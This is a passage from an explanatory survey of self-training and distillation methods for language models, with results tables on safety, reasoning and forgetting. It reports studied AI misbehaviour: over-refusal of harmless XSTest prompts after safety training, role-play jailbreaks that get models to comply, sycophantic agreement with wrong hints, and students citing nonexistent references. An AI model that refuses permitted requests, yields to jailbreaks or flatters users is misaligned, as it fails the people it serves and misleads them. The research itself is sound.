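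The safety gains were also uneven. On another benchmark, BeaverTails-V, the trained model still gave harmful responses 30.0% of the time, down from 61.8%.

### Rewriting outside answers

A developer who already has teacher-written data can ask the target model to rewrite it. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) had s1.1-7B rewrite the reasoning and answers from three safety datasets in its own words. If a rewrite was too long or discussed the rewriting task, they kept the original. They then fine-tuned all the model's parameters.

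| Training data | Reasoning, original data | Reasoning, rewritten data | Safety, original data | Safety, rewritten data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 99.5 | 96.3 |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 98.4 | 98.1 |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 98.4 | 98.4 |

Before training, the model scored 57.8 on reasoning and 38.3 on safety (higher is better for both). Rewriting recovered much of the drop in reasoning score with the first and third datasets, but all three models remained far below the original 57.8.

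Training on STAR-1 lowered this model's reasoning score by 17 points, but it did not harm the reasoning of Qwen3-1.7B or Qwen3-4B in the ThinkSafe experiments, which used LoRA and a learning rate one-fifth as high. The safety tax therefore depends on more than the dataset.

Rewriting helped most with DirectRefusal, where the thought in every example is the same sentence, "I should not answer this question!" In one rewritten example it becomes "For safety, I must not answer this question," which barely changes the reasoning. Some of the 30-point gain may come from no longer training on the same sentence a thousand times, and another model's rewrites might provide that benefit too. Xie and colleagues didn't test this possibility, but De la Fuente and Conmy's comparison of rewrites by different models suggests that it matters somewhat which model writes them.

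With the total fixed at 600 examples, accuracy rose fairly steadily as more of them were rewritten, from 29.0% with none to 66.4% with all. Rewriting also helped a 32B model, whose reasoning average fell less after training on rewritten data (from 68.4 to 60.1) than after training on the originals (to 47.0).

With QLoRA, a form of LoRA that uses less memory, training on rewritten data raised safety to 98.7 without reducing reasoning performance. Training on the original data didn't reduce it either, but three of the four safety scores were exactly the same as before training. The model probably learned almost nothing in that run, so it isn't a useful comparison.

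### Ten examples can activate refusal

Xie and colleagues also trained s1.1-7B on just ten examples from each original dataset. Its safety score rose from 38.3 to 89.3 with DirectRefusal, 98.2 with STAR-1 and 88.4 with R1-ACT. Ten examples can't teach a model what is harmful across so many topics, so the model must already have known most of it, as ThinkSafe also assumes.

After training on ten examples, the model failed to answer between 48% and 70% of the harmless XSTest prompts, none of which it had refused before. After training on all 959 examples from R1-ACT, it failed to answer 19%. The ten examples were all harmful requests, while the full dataset includes 100 harmless ones.

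This suggests that developers should spend less effort collecting refusals and more on the harmless requests that a cautious model is likely to get wrong. It also makes outside data less risky, because a few outside refusals may be enough. Accuracy fell from 56.6% to 16.4% as the number of original DirectRefusal examples used in training increased from 100.

### Fresh answers to clean prompts

Some models refuse a harmful request when a user asks directly but comply when the request is part of a role-play. Consistency training teaches the model to respond to the second prompt as it did to the first. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) recorded a model's answers to clean prompts, then trained it to give the same answers when the prompt also contained a jailbreak or a misleading hint.

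The main reason given for using the model's own answers in consistency training is that stored answers go out of date. If a developer changes its rules on what to refuse, an old dataset still teaches the old rules. Old answers may also come from a weaker model and teach its lower standard of writing or reasoning. With consistency training, the developer stores only the prompts and the text around them. Each new model generates its own targets, which reflect the rules and abilities it has already learned.

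The benefit was clear for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken opinion. A typical prompt states that the user likes answer A, then asks what 2 + 2 is, with 5 as answer A. Before this training, Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted such hints 86.0% of the time and scored 90.3% on MMLU. Training on old answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo lowered its resistance to 81.4% and its MMLU score to 66.4%. Training on its own fresh answers instead gave 89.2% and 89.1%. GPT-3.5 Turbo was a much weaker model, so this comparison can't show how much of the difference came from who wrote the answers and how much from their quality.

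For jailbreaks, the older answers came from the previous generation of the same model family, and the results were mixed:

| Model and training answers | Jailbreaks that succeeded | XSTest prompts answered | Harmless WildJailbreak prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, no training | 76.4% | 93.0% | 97.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B, answers from Gemma 2 | 6.1% | 83.3% | 69.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B, own answers | 11.0% | 93.0% | 89.4% |
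| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no training | 67.8% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, answers from Gemini 2.0 Flash | 11.2% | 82.6% | 87.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, own answers | 2.9% | 77.9% | 73.1% |

Training on its own answers made Gemma more willing to help than training on the older answers did, but made Gemini less willing. The over-refusal tests were small, with 86 prompts from XSTest and 105 from WildJailbreak. All three models tested scored slightly higher on MMLU, by 0.5 to 1.6 points, when trained on their own answers than when trained on the older ones.

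Consistency training can't fix a bad answer to the clean prompt, and it could make a model consistently unsafe. Irpan and colleagues avoided this by keeping only prompts that the model refused when asked directly. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) cites a later experiment in which this kind of training worsened existing misalignment.

### What a clean test would hold fixed

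Most of these comparisons change more than the source of the training responses. ThinkSafe and SafeChain use the same prompts, but only ThinkSafe adds a refusal instruction, and their filters differ. STAR-1 has different prompts and far fewer examples. Rewriting keeps the prompts and the decision to refuse, but can change an example's length. In one STAR-1 example, rewriting turned a long deliberation about breaking into a gun safe into a short decision and a plan for the reply.

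A controlled test would give the student and several teachers the same harmful and harmless prompts, with the same guide. It would keep only the prompts that every model answered acceptably, so that no model had an easier set. The datasets would also need the same share of refusals, a similar reasoning format and about the same number of tokens. The student would be trained on each dataset with the same settings and several random seeds. Since models differ partly in the length of their answers, a second version could let length vary and measure the effect.

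The test should also compare models at the same rate of harmful answers. In the jailbreak table, models refused more harmless requests when trained on the data that made them block more attacks. Gemini might have looked less cautious if the researchers had stopped training it on its own answers when 11.2% of jailbreaks still succeeded, the rate it reached when trained on the older answers.

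## Experiments with a model as its own teacher

A developer can use outside demonstrations without training a model to copy them word for word. The model gets a demonstration in its prompt while it writes or scores an answer, and is then trained on its own text. In most tests, this taught a new task with less forgetting than ordinary SFT. But some models lost most of what they had gained when they learned several tasks in a row. Reasoning models also often got worse at long maths problems, probably because a teacher with the solution in its prompt gives low probability to expressions of doubt, so the student learns to check its work less.

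### Rewriting demonstrations before training

Yang, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, gave Llama-2-7b-chat each training question and its reference answer, and told it to write its own response using the reference as a guide. They then removed the reference from the prompt and ran SFT on the rewritten answers. If a rewritten maths solution reached a different final answer from the reference, they used the reference answer instead.

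The first three columns of the table show accuracy. The last shows how often GPT-4 chose the model's answer over one from an older OpenAI model.

| Training data | Function calls | School maths | Coding | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6% | 29.4% | 13.4% | 66.0% |
| Function calls, original | 34.8% | 21.5% | 9.8% | 35.5% |
| Function calls, rewritten | 36.6% | 29.1% | 15.2% | 67.7% |
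| Maths, original | 17.9% | 31.9% | 12.2% | 23.4% |
| Maths, rewritten | 17.9% | 34.4% | 14.6% | 66.7% |
| Coding, original | 3.6% | 23.2% | 18.9% | 76.5% |
| Coding, rewritten | 8.0% | 24.9% | 18.3% | 76.1% |

Rewriting prevented most of the damage from the first two datasets, and the model learned the target task at least as well. It helped less with the coding data, where accuracy on function calls still fell by more than half. The coding test has only 164 problems, so differences of a few points mean little. The drops in preference are much larger, though some may have occurred because the model adopted the short, bare answers in the training data.

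Rewriting also helped preserve safety training. After SFT on Dolly, a set of general instructions, the share of jailbreak prompts that the model handled safely fell from 89% to 27%, but only to 73% when the answers were rewritten. Yang and colleagues judged safety by searching for keywords, so these figures are rough.

### Scoring the model's own attempts

Rewriting happens only once, before training. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, had the model write new answers throughout training instead. (Confusingly, both groups call their method Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning, or SDFT.) The method uses two copies of the model, a student that sees only the question and a teacher that also sees a demonstration. For each question:

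1. The student samples an answer.
2. The teacher receives the question, the demonstration and an instruction to answer in its own way.
3. Software places the student's answer after the teacher's prompt and records the teacher's probabilities for the next token at every position. The teacher writes nothing itself.
4. An update moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.
5. The teacher's parameters move 1% to 5% of the way towards the student's.

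Let x be the question, c the demonstration and y the student's answer, with y_t as its token at position t and y_<t as the tokens before that. If p_θ is the student and p_φ the teacher, the loss is

L(θ) = KL( p_θ(y | x) ‖ p_φ(y | x, c) )

= the average, over answers y from the student, of Σ_t ln( p_θ(y_t | x, y_<t) / p_φ(y_t | x, c, y_<t) ).

Leaving out c and using a different model as the teacher gives the loss for ordinary on-policy distillation.

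Shenfeld and colleagues compare the two copies' probabilities for every possible next token, which is less noisy than using only the token the student chose. Their gradient ignores how an early token affects later ones, but correcting for this did not measurably help. They also found that forward KL at each position worked better than the reverse KL in the formula.

ToolAlpaca, a dataset of requests that require calls to software tools, includes a service with one function that fetches a random picture of an axolotl and another that searches by colour and size. Suppose a user wants a small albino axolotl. The student gives the random function a probability of 0.8 and the search function 0.2. The demonstration calls the search function, so the teacher gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The reverse KL at this position is

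0.8 · ln(0.8/0.1) + 0.2 · ln(0.2/0.9) ≈ 1.66 − 0.30 = 1.36.

The update makes the student more likely to call the search function. Where the two copies already agree, such as on the punctuation around the call, the loss is near zero, so the update changes little. SFT on the demonstration would also train the student to copy the demonstration's wording, even where the student's own wording was fine.

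The method depends on the teacher using the demonstration well. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42% of the ToolAlpaca tasks without a demonstration and all of them with one in its prompt. The perfect score is unsurprising because the demonstration contains the correct call, but the researchers also read 50 of the teacher's reasoning traces and found all of them valid. The teacher's KL divergence from the original model was 0.68 nats, compared with 1.26 for a model trained on the demonstrations by SFT.

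### Gains and forgetting with demonstrations

The main experiments trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on chemistry questions, tool use or medical questions. In each pair below, the first number is accuracy on the new task and the second is the average on six general benchmarks.

| Training | Chemistry | Tool use | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1 / 65.5 | 42.9 / 65.5 | 30.1 / 65.5 |
| SFT on demonstrations | 66.2 / 53.4 | 63.2 / 56.0 | 35.5 / 60.2 |
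| SFT, then distillation from the original model | 66.0 / 60.2 | 63.1 / 63.7 | 35.6 / 62.6 |
| Self-distillation | 70.2 / 64.5 | 70.6 / 65.4 | 40.2 / 65.4 |

Models learned more with self-distillation than with SFT on every task, and they forgot much less. Self-distillation also did better than the repair method from Thinking Machines, shown in the third row. Some forgetting doesn't show in the averages, however. After chemistry training, the model's score on IFEval, the instruction-following test, fell from 74.3 to 66.8 with self-distillation and to 35.3 with SFT. When one model learned all three tasks in turn, it kept the earlier skills with self-distillation but not with SFT.

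The quality of the teacher explains only part of the benefit. On tool use, Shenfeld and colleagues also trained students on fixed answers written by the teacher, using either SFT or training to match the teacher's token probabilities. These students did better than those trained by ordinary SFT, but worse than those trained on their own fresh attempts.

The researchers also tried to teach the model new facts, using Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025. The model answered 89% of the questions completely correctly after self-distillation, compared with 80% after SFT. On questions that used the facts indirectly, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year, the scores were 98% and 80%.

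But in this comparison, the self-distillation teacher saw both the article and the answer, while SFT used only the questions and answers. When the teacher saw the article without the answer, the student scored 75%. When the teacher saw only the answer, and so had the same information as SFT, the student did worse still, and self-distillation taught these facts less effectively than SFT.

Small models benefit less from self-distillation because they are worse at using a demonstration in their prompt. On chemistry, self-distillation was worse than SFT for a 3B model, but better by four points for a 7B model and seven for a 14B model. It used about 2.5 times as much computation as SFT and took about four times as long. It was also poor at turning a model that answers directly into one that reasons at length, because a demonstration in the prompt doesn't change how the teacher answers very much.

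### Learning from error messages

A teacher can also use feedback on a failed attempt instead of a demonstration. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) calls this method Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). In the paper's example, a user asks for a Python function that returns the numbers from 1 to n. The student writes one, and the feedback is "Don't include n." With that feedback in its prompt, the teacher gives a lower probability than the student did to the part of the code that sets the end of the range, and a similar probability to nearly everything else.

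In programming tasks, the feedback can be an error message or a failed test. If the student solves the same problem on another attempt, the teacher's prompt also includes that solution. GRPO, by contrast, gives every token in an attempt the same score.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on competitive programming problems and tested it for forgetting on three other benchmarks. They also ran supervised fine-tuning on correct answers that the original model wrote with feedback in its prompt.

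| Training | Programming | Other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.9 | 43.5 |
| SFT on the self-teacher's correct answers | 42.7 | 41.4 |
| GRPO | 41.2 | 41.8 |
| SDPO | 48.8 | 42.4 |

SFT on the self-teacher's answers achieved about 70% of SDPO's gain and beat GRPO, so a large part of the benefit came from the feedback itself. SDPO's further gain of six points doesn't seem to require the teacher to improve during training, because SDPO with a frozen teacher also reached 48.8%. Fresh attempts and token-by-token scoring more likely explain it. When Hübotter and colleagues averaged the teacher's token scores into one score per answer, the model did worse than with full SDPO but still better than with GRPO.

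Models trained with any of the three methods forgot little, and their results differed by only about a point. SDPO's advantage in learning varied by task. Across science and tool-use tasks without error messages, SDPO averaged 70.2% and GRPO 66.6%. Most of that gap came from one Olmo model's chemistry score, which was 80.0% with SDPO and 56.7% with GRPO. GRPO did better on biology with both models tested.

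On average, SDPO's answers were less than a third as long as GRPO's. On one chemistry question, the GRPO model used "Wait" 25 times in a wrong answer of 5,549 tokens, while the SDPO model answered correctly in 764 tokens. Hübotter and colleagues present this brevity as more efficient reasoning. It was probably an improvement on these tasks, but results on harder maths problems suggest that answers can become too short.

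### Letting the teacher write some of the tokens

One weakness of scoring the student's own attempts is that the teacher soon has little to correct. Suppose a user asks about a company's marketing team, and the student, which has no information about the company, begins a generic description of marketing. A teacher with the company's documents in its prompt would have started differently, but after that generic opening it mostly predicts the same continuation as the student.

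In *Speculative Self-Distillation enables Efficient Knowledge Internalization*, Talaei, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that on chemistry questions, the disagreement between teacher and student was 3.3 times as large in the first quarter of an answer as in the last. When the teacher wrote the whole answer, disagreement stayed high and the student learned faster, but its final accuracy was lower.

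One method uses two copies of a model, a student and a teacher. The student writes by default, and the method compares the two copies' predictions before each token. If the predictions differ by more than a set threshold, the teacher chooses that token and the student then continues. The loss covers every token, including those the teacher chose. In one experiment, the teacher wrote up to 43% of the tokens early in training and 1% to 5% by the end.

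The forgetting tests used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and chemistry data from the same source that Shenfeld and colleagues used. "SFT" here means training on answers the model wrote when its prompt included a demonstration, so all three methods used the same teacher.

| Who writes the training answers | Chemistry | Change on six general benchmarks | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (no training) | 34.2 | | 72.9 |
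| Teacher (SFT) | 65.0 | −6.6 | 47.0 |
| Student | 71.0 | −4.5 | 49.5 |
| Student, with some tokens from the teacher | 73.5 | −1.4 | 66.8 |

The mixed method caused the least forgetting, even though its answers were not fully on-policy. But over 90% of its advantage over training on student-written answers came from IFEval. On the other five benchmarks combined, the two methods were nearly equal.

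The size of the advantage is also uncertain. When the student wrote every answer, Shenfeld and colleagues reported an average loss of only 1.0 point, while Talaei and colleagues measured 4.5 on the same model and six benchmarks. That 3.5-point difference is larger than the difference between the mixed and on-policy methods. With Qwen3-4B, none of the methods caused much forgetting. The reduction in training tokens is better supported. Over three tasks, the mixed method came within 1.4 points of the on-policy method's best accuracy while training on 38% to 69% fewer tokens.

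### Forgetting over a sequence of tasks

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, trained models on maths, science, tool use and coding, in that order. Models learned the first two tasks faster with SDPO than with GRPO. SDPO raised the maths score from 32.7% to 56.4%, while GRPO raised it to 44.7%. But by the end of the sequence, the SDPO model's maths score had fallen to 34.4%, and its tool-use score was 9.9%, compared with 48.9% before any training. In a version of SDPO whose teacher moved 5% of the way towards the student at every step, scores fell to near zero after the third task. The GRPO model finished above the original model in every category.

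Wang and colleagues ran SDPO with ten times GRPO's learning rate and four times as many questions per step, for the same number of steps, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the damage came from the method rather than these settings. They took the learning rates from the SDPO paper, so the rates reflect that paper's recommendations.

If the teacher always has the student's current parameters, random errors in the student affect the teacher's next scores, and training can become unstable. A frozen teacher avoids this but gradually falls behind the student. In the maths experiment, a teacher that moved 5% of the way towards the student's parameters at every step gave an average score of 65.3 over five benchmarks, and a frozen one gave 71.9. Replacing the frozen teacher with a fresh copy of the student every ten steps gave 72.9.

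Wang and colleagues also explain why sampling from the student doesn't guarantee a small change in its behaviour. As in the earlier argument about filtered answers, the closest target with a given accuracy keeps the starting model's own mix of correct answers and of wrong ones. A teacher can change that mix too. Suppose a model can solve a problem with either a long answer or a short one, and the teacher has seen a short solution:

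| Distribution | Long, correct | Short, correct | Wrong | KL from the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Closest with 80% correct | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.33 |
| Teacher | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 1.03 |

The teacher's target and the target for RL with a pass-or-fail reward both give correct answers 80% of the time. But the teacher also changes how the model reaches those answers, while the pass-or-fail reward scores all correct answers equally. It is less certain that this extra change causes more forgetting, because KL divergence only moderately predicts forgetting in language models.

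These results conflict with those of Shenfeld and colleagues, who reported success in training a model on three tasks in sequence. Their teacher had an expert demonstration for every question, while SDPO often relies on the student's own successful attempts. The models, tasks and training settings also differed, and nobody has tested which difference matters.

### Teachers that have seen the solution

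Self-distillation has a more specific problem with models that reason at length before answering. Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, trained five of these models on maths problems, with a full solution in the teacher's prompt. All five then scored 0.8 to 6.4 points lower on three competition tests when allowed up to about 39,000 tokens per answer. The three models also tested with limits of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens did about as well as before or better. Training had shortened their reasoning and removed much of the benefit of thinking for longer.

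The training answers had a limit of 4,096 tokens, which might seem to explain the shortening. To check, the researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B under the same limit with different teachers:

| Teacher | Average on the three tests |
|---|---|
| None (no training) | 37.2% |
| Qwen3-8B without the solution | 39.2% |
| Qwen3-8B with the solution | 35.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B with the solution | 30.8% |

With the larger teacher, adding the solution turned an improvement into a decline. The token limit can't be the whole cause, since it was the same in both runs.

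As in the SFT experiment by Kim and colleagues, a model given the solution has little reason to hesitate. So when it scores an attempt by a student without the solution, it gives low probability to the student's hesitations, even useful ones. In one attempt that reached the right answer, the student wrote "but" as it began to reconsider a step. The larger teacher, when given the solution, rated that word about 330,000 times less likely than the student did (a log probability 12.7 lower).

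The trained students used words like "wait" less often. Qwen3-1.7B originally used "wait" 3.9 times per thousand tokens. The rate was 3.8 after training with the larger teacher when it didn't have the solution, and 2.5 when it did. Although the students wrote their own training answers, the teacher determined what they learned from each one.

The evidence for this explanation is suggestive, but Kaur and colleagues say it doesn't establish the cause. Across the five self-distilled models, words for checking became 17% less frequent, while words for backtracking became only 2.5% less frequent. These changes may be too small to explain the whole loss of accuracy, though the models also wrote shorter answers, which gave them fewer chances to find mistakes.

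Self-distillation doesn't always harm reasoning models. Shenfeld and colleagues trained Olmo-3-7B-Think on medical answers that contained no reasoning. Self-distillation raised its accuracy from 31.2% to 43.7%, while SFT reduced it to 23.5%. Its answers became 9% shorter after self-distillation and 29% shorter after SFT. The demonstrations gave the teacher no confident chain of reasoning to follow, and medical questions may need less backtracking than competition maths.

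A student can also learn to refer to information that only its teacher was given. Shenfeld and colleagues found that some students began answers with phrases such as "Based on the text..." even though their prompts contained no such text. The teacher's prompt did contain one, so the teacher gave those words a high probability. Leaving the first few tokens out of the loss largely stopped this.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steering the Teacher*, found a more serious version in reasoning models, which learned while training on their own samples to justify reasoning steps by citing a nonexistent reference. Their remedy changes the teacher's internal activations while it scores an answer, so that the teacher is less likely to mention the reference and more likely to support reconsideration. On competition maths, this improved accuracy over ordinary self-distillation and returned both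 behaviours to their original rates.

### Compatible habits and something new to teach

Li, Zuo and colleagues concluded in 2026 that on-policy distillation works only if the teacher's way of reasoning is compatible with the student's and the teacher has something new to teach. Their comparison of two 4B teachers, described earlier, supports the first condition.

A teacher copied from the student already answers in a similar way, but anything new it teaches has to come from its prompt, and adding to the prompt doesn't always help. When Hübotter and colleagues added the student's failed attempt to the teacher's prompt in their feedback experiments, the share of the teacher's answers that produced the same test output as the student's rose from 10% to 30%. Students trained with that teacher scored 44.5% on the programming problems, compared with 48.3% without the attempt in the prompt.

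Kaur and colleagues found that including a full solution in the teacher's prompt, rather than only the final answer, helped the student more when it had to be brief but harmed it more when it could reason at length. With only the final answer, students stayed closer to their original accuracy and response length. A full solution gives the teacher more information to pass on, but can make its responses less compatible with the student's. Developers training reasoning models may therefore do better with short hints than with complete solutions, although even the final answer alone was mildly harmful at the longest lengths.

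## Studies of what self-training cannot add and what it can amplify

Training on a model's own samples works badly when the model almost never produces a good answer, and it can spread faults that the filter misses. Hints and partial credit can often get around the first problem. The well-known collapse of models trained on their own output occurs over many rounds with no real data and no filter. But a single guided round can be enough to pass on an unwanted trait.

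### Answers the model almost never gives

A filter can only keep what the model samples. If a model answers a question correctly with probability p, its chance of at least one correct answer in k independent attempts is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model that answers a question correctly 1 time in 10 has a 99.9% chance of at least one correct answer in 64 attempts, and averages about six. If it succeeds 1 time in 100,000, the chance is 0.064%. A developer with 10,000 questions that hard would have to draw 640,000 samples to get correct answers to about six of them, and the model would learn nothing from the rest.

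Mistakes by the filter make this worse. Suppose it accepts one in every thousand wrong answers. When the model succeeds 1 time in 10, about 99% of the accepted answers are right. When it succeeds 1 time in 100,000, about 99% of them are wrong, so even a developer who generated millions of samples would train the model mostly on errors.

Only the success rate with the guide matters, so a hint that raises success from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 removes the problem for that question. *Learn Hard Problems During RL with Reference Guided Fine-tuning* (2026) takes this approach, interleaving the model's own reasoning with expert solutions before RL begins. The expert then supplies the missing step, even though the model writes part of the training text.

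### Whether RL extends a model's range

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued that RL doesn't overcome this limit in practice, although it might do so gradually, since each update changes what the model samples next. They compared models on maths, programming and visual reasoning before and after RL with automatically checked answers, which many papers call RLVR.

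The RL models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. With 128 attempts per problem on the Minerva maths benchmark, a 32B model solved about 9% more of the problems before RL than after it. In another run, RL raised accuracy on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell.

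To check whether lucky guesses explained the result, the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest school maths problems each model could solve. The original model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems and the RL model for 23 of 25, so guessing doesn't explain it. Making the RL model's sampling more random didn't close the gap. Adding a KL penalty, which holds a model near its starting point, lowered pass@128 and left first-attempt accuracy about the same, so the penalty doesn't necessarily preserve the range of problems a model can solve.

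Outside data did extend the range of problems the model could solve. A version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions beat the original at both small and large numbers of attempts. This is probably the strongest evidence for demonstrations, although it comes from one student and one much stronger teacher.

RL can raise a model's first-attempt accuracy while lowering the share of problems it solves within several attempts. Suppose algebra solves 80% of a set of problems, geometry solves the other 20%, and neither works on the other's problems. A model that picks each method half the time gets 50% right on the first attempt. If RL makes it choose algebra 90% of the time, first-attempt accuracy rises to 74%. With two attempts, the RL model still leads by 83% to 75%. With three, the original model leads by 87.5% to 85.3%, because the RL model rarely tries geometry.

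Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, proves a general version. In Liu's model, RL changes the probability w_j of each solution strategy in proportion to

w_j · exp(τ · f_j),

where f_j is the strategy's average success over all problems and τ is the amount of training. If every strategy is the only one that works on some problems, any gain in average accuracy lowers the success rate on at least one problem. Liu says that this settles the dispute, but the proof takes the list of strategies and their success rates as fixed. It can't rule out RL that teaches a new strategy or improves an old one, which is what the dispute is about.

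Other results support the view that short RL runs mostly bring out what a model can already do. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school maths problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got right only after RL. The original model solved each of them at least once in 64 attempts. Much of the gain from short training came from better formatting, though longer training also improved reasoning modestly. According to *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026), RL changes the probabilities of a model's outputs without reshaping its internal representations of arithmetic errors.

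### Longer training and partial credit

The main reply in 2025 was that RL can teach new skills if it runs long enough and the reward gives the model something to learn from. ProRL had already reported that prolonged RL extended a model's range on puzzles it was bad at. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, ran a cleaner test using Manufactoria, a puzzle game about factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They turned the game into a new programming language and wrote new puzzles, so no model could have seen the solutions in pretraining.

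In one family of puzzles, the program must accept any robot whose tape contains a given sequence of colours. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of them in 128 attempts each, and the model learned nothing from RL with a pass-or-fail reward. The researchers then rewarded each program for the share of test cases it passed. This soon stopped helping, but by then the model occasionally wrote a correct program. After they switched back to the pass-or-fail reward, fewer than 1% of programs were correct for about 450 steps. Accuracy then jumped, and the final model solved the whole family.

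Partial credit works because it splits one very unlikely success into several less unlikely ones. Suppose a program needs five independent parts, and the model gets each right 1 time in 10. It gets all five right 1 time in 100,000, so 64 attempts will almost certainly all fail. But about five of those attempts will have at least two correct parts, and RL can reinforce them. Once the model gets each part right half the time, about two attempts in 64 will be completely correct. The model still writes all the training text, but the test cases supply the information it lacked.

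This doesn't work for every skill. On a harder family of Manufactoria problems, the model passed more test cases but never wrote a fully correct program. Practice on an easier family could replace partial credit, but only when the two families were closely related. In a separate experiment with programs that simulate bouncing balls, the trained model had 60% to 70% success on some combinations of skills it had practised separately, but its success rate stayed near zero on problems that needed a qualitatively different approach.

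*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports a similar benefit from partial credit. Qwen3-1.7B produced a target behaviour about 0.5% of the time, and RL with pass-or-fail rewards did not teach it the behaviour. RL with more detailed rewards raised the rate to nearly 50%.

Models may still need demonstrations to start learning some skills. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models had to solve chains of small algebra problems, using each result in the next problem. RL taught them to solve chains of three to five problems if earlier SFT had included chains of two. Without those examples, RL brought no improvement, although the models could solve the individual problems. The paper cites an earlier study in which RL did teach this kind of combination, so the need for examples may depend on the task.

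### Gains hidden by losses

By 2026, several studies had found that both sides were partly right. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, tracked problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had failed in all 256 attempts. During ordinary RL, some of these became solvable, but a larger number of previously solvable problems became unsolvable, so total pass@256 fell.

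Some problems labelled "unsolvable" here may have been solvable on rare attempts. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 tries on average has a 77% chance of failing all 256 attempts, so some of the new solutions may have been rare answers that became more common. The difference between a rare solution and none matters little to a developer, because an answer that rare has no practical use.

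Chen and colleagues attribute the losses to training for too long on problems the model can already solve. A model that solves a problem one time in eight will almost certainly solve it within 256 attempts, so more training on that problem can't extend the range of problems it can solve. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the data, average accuracy on two benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts (pass@256) fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

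Their remedy, Bayesian Boundary Gating (BBG), gives the most weight to problems the model fails in all eight training attempts. With their settings, it skips problems the model solves at least half the time. The table compares BBG with REINFORCE, the older RL algorithm described earlier.

| Benchmark | Original, 1 attempt | BBG, 1 attempt | Original, 256 attempts | REINFORCE, 256 attempts | BBG, 256 attempts |
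|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 64.5 | 75.6 | 96.2 | 92.0 | 96.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 28.5 | 37.1 | 78.5 | 68.7 | 78.5 |
| MinervaMath | 24.4 | 37.1 | 80.9 | 72.4 | 81.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 7.4 | 9.9 | 53.3 | 50.0 | 63.3 |

BBG prevented the loss of range on all four benchmarks and kept most of the gain in first-attempt accuracy. The evidence that it extended the range is weaker, because three of the four changes in pass@256 are under half a point and the ten-point gain on AIME is only three of its 30 problems.

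Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, suggest why the 2025 studies disagreed. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on hard maths problems, easy ones or a full mixture. On OlympiadBench, pass@128 rose from 68.8% to 69.9% with the hard problems, but fell to 66.4% with the easy ones and 67.9% with the mixture. Longer training on hard problems lowered pass@128 overall, but steadily raised it on problems the original model had never solved.

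They conclude that on familiar maths, a model forgets how to solve enough easy problems to hide its gains on hard ones. On an unfamiliar task such as Manufactoria, it has almost nothing to forget, so the gains show. This explanation fits the results on both sides, although the gains on maths were small and the hard set excluded problems that remained unsolved after RL.

More attempts per problem during training might also protect rare solutions. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds that when RL uses few samples, the model is most likely to lose the ability to solve problems it solved only occasionally. In a simulation, *BroRL* (2025) eliminated such losses by taking many more samples. But when Yue and colleagues increased the number of samples from 8 to 32, the range of problems the model could solve improved only slightly, and the original model still solved more at large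 k.

The coverage limit is therefore real, but RL can move it. These experiments used models of 32 billion parameters or fewer, mostly in short runs, so they provide little evidence about the limits of the largest RL runs. All of them had a reliable automatic checker. A developer doing one round of SFT on guided samples can't sample again during training to find a missing answer, so the success rate under the guide matters more there than in RL.

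### Lost variety over many rounds

A model that can produce good answers may still lose variety if it trains repeatedly on its own output. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) gave the best-known demonstration in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, trained the next model on its output, and repeated this for several generations. Later models produced too much of the most probable text, and also made errors that the first model would almost never have made.

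This is consistent with the earlier result that training on unfiltered samples changes nothing on average, because a model can still lose a rare behaviour permanently by chance. Suppose a behaviour appears in one answer in 1,000, and each new model copies the frequencies in a sample of 1,000 answers. The sample has a 37% chance of containing no example of the behaviour, and then no later model will show it. Other samples will contain too many examples, which keeps the average change at zero, but the behaviour can't come back once it is lost.

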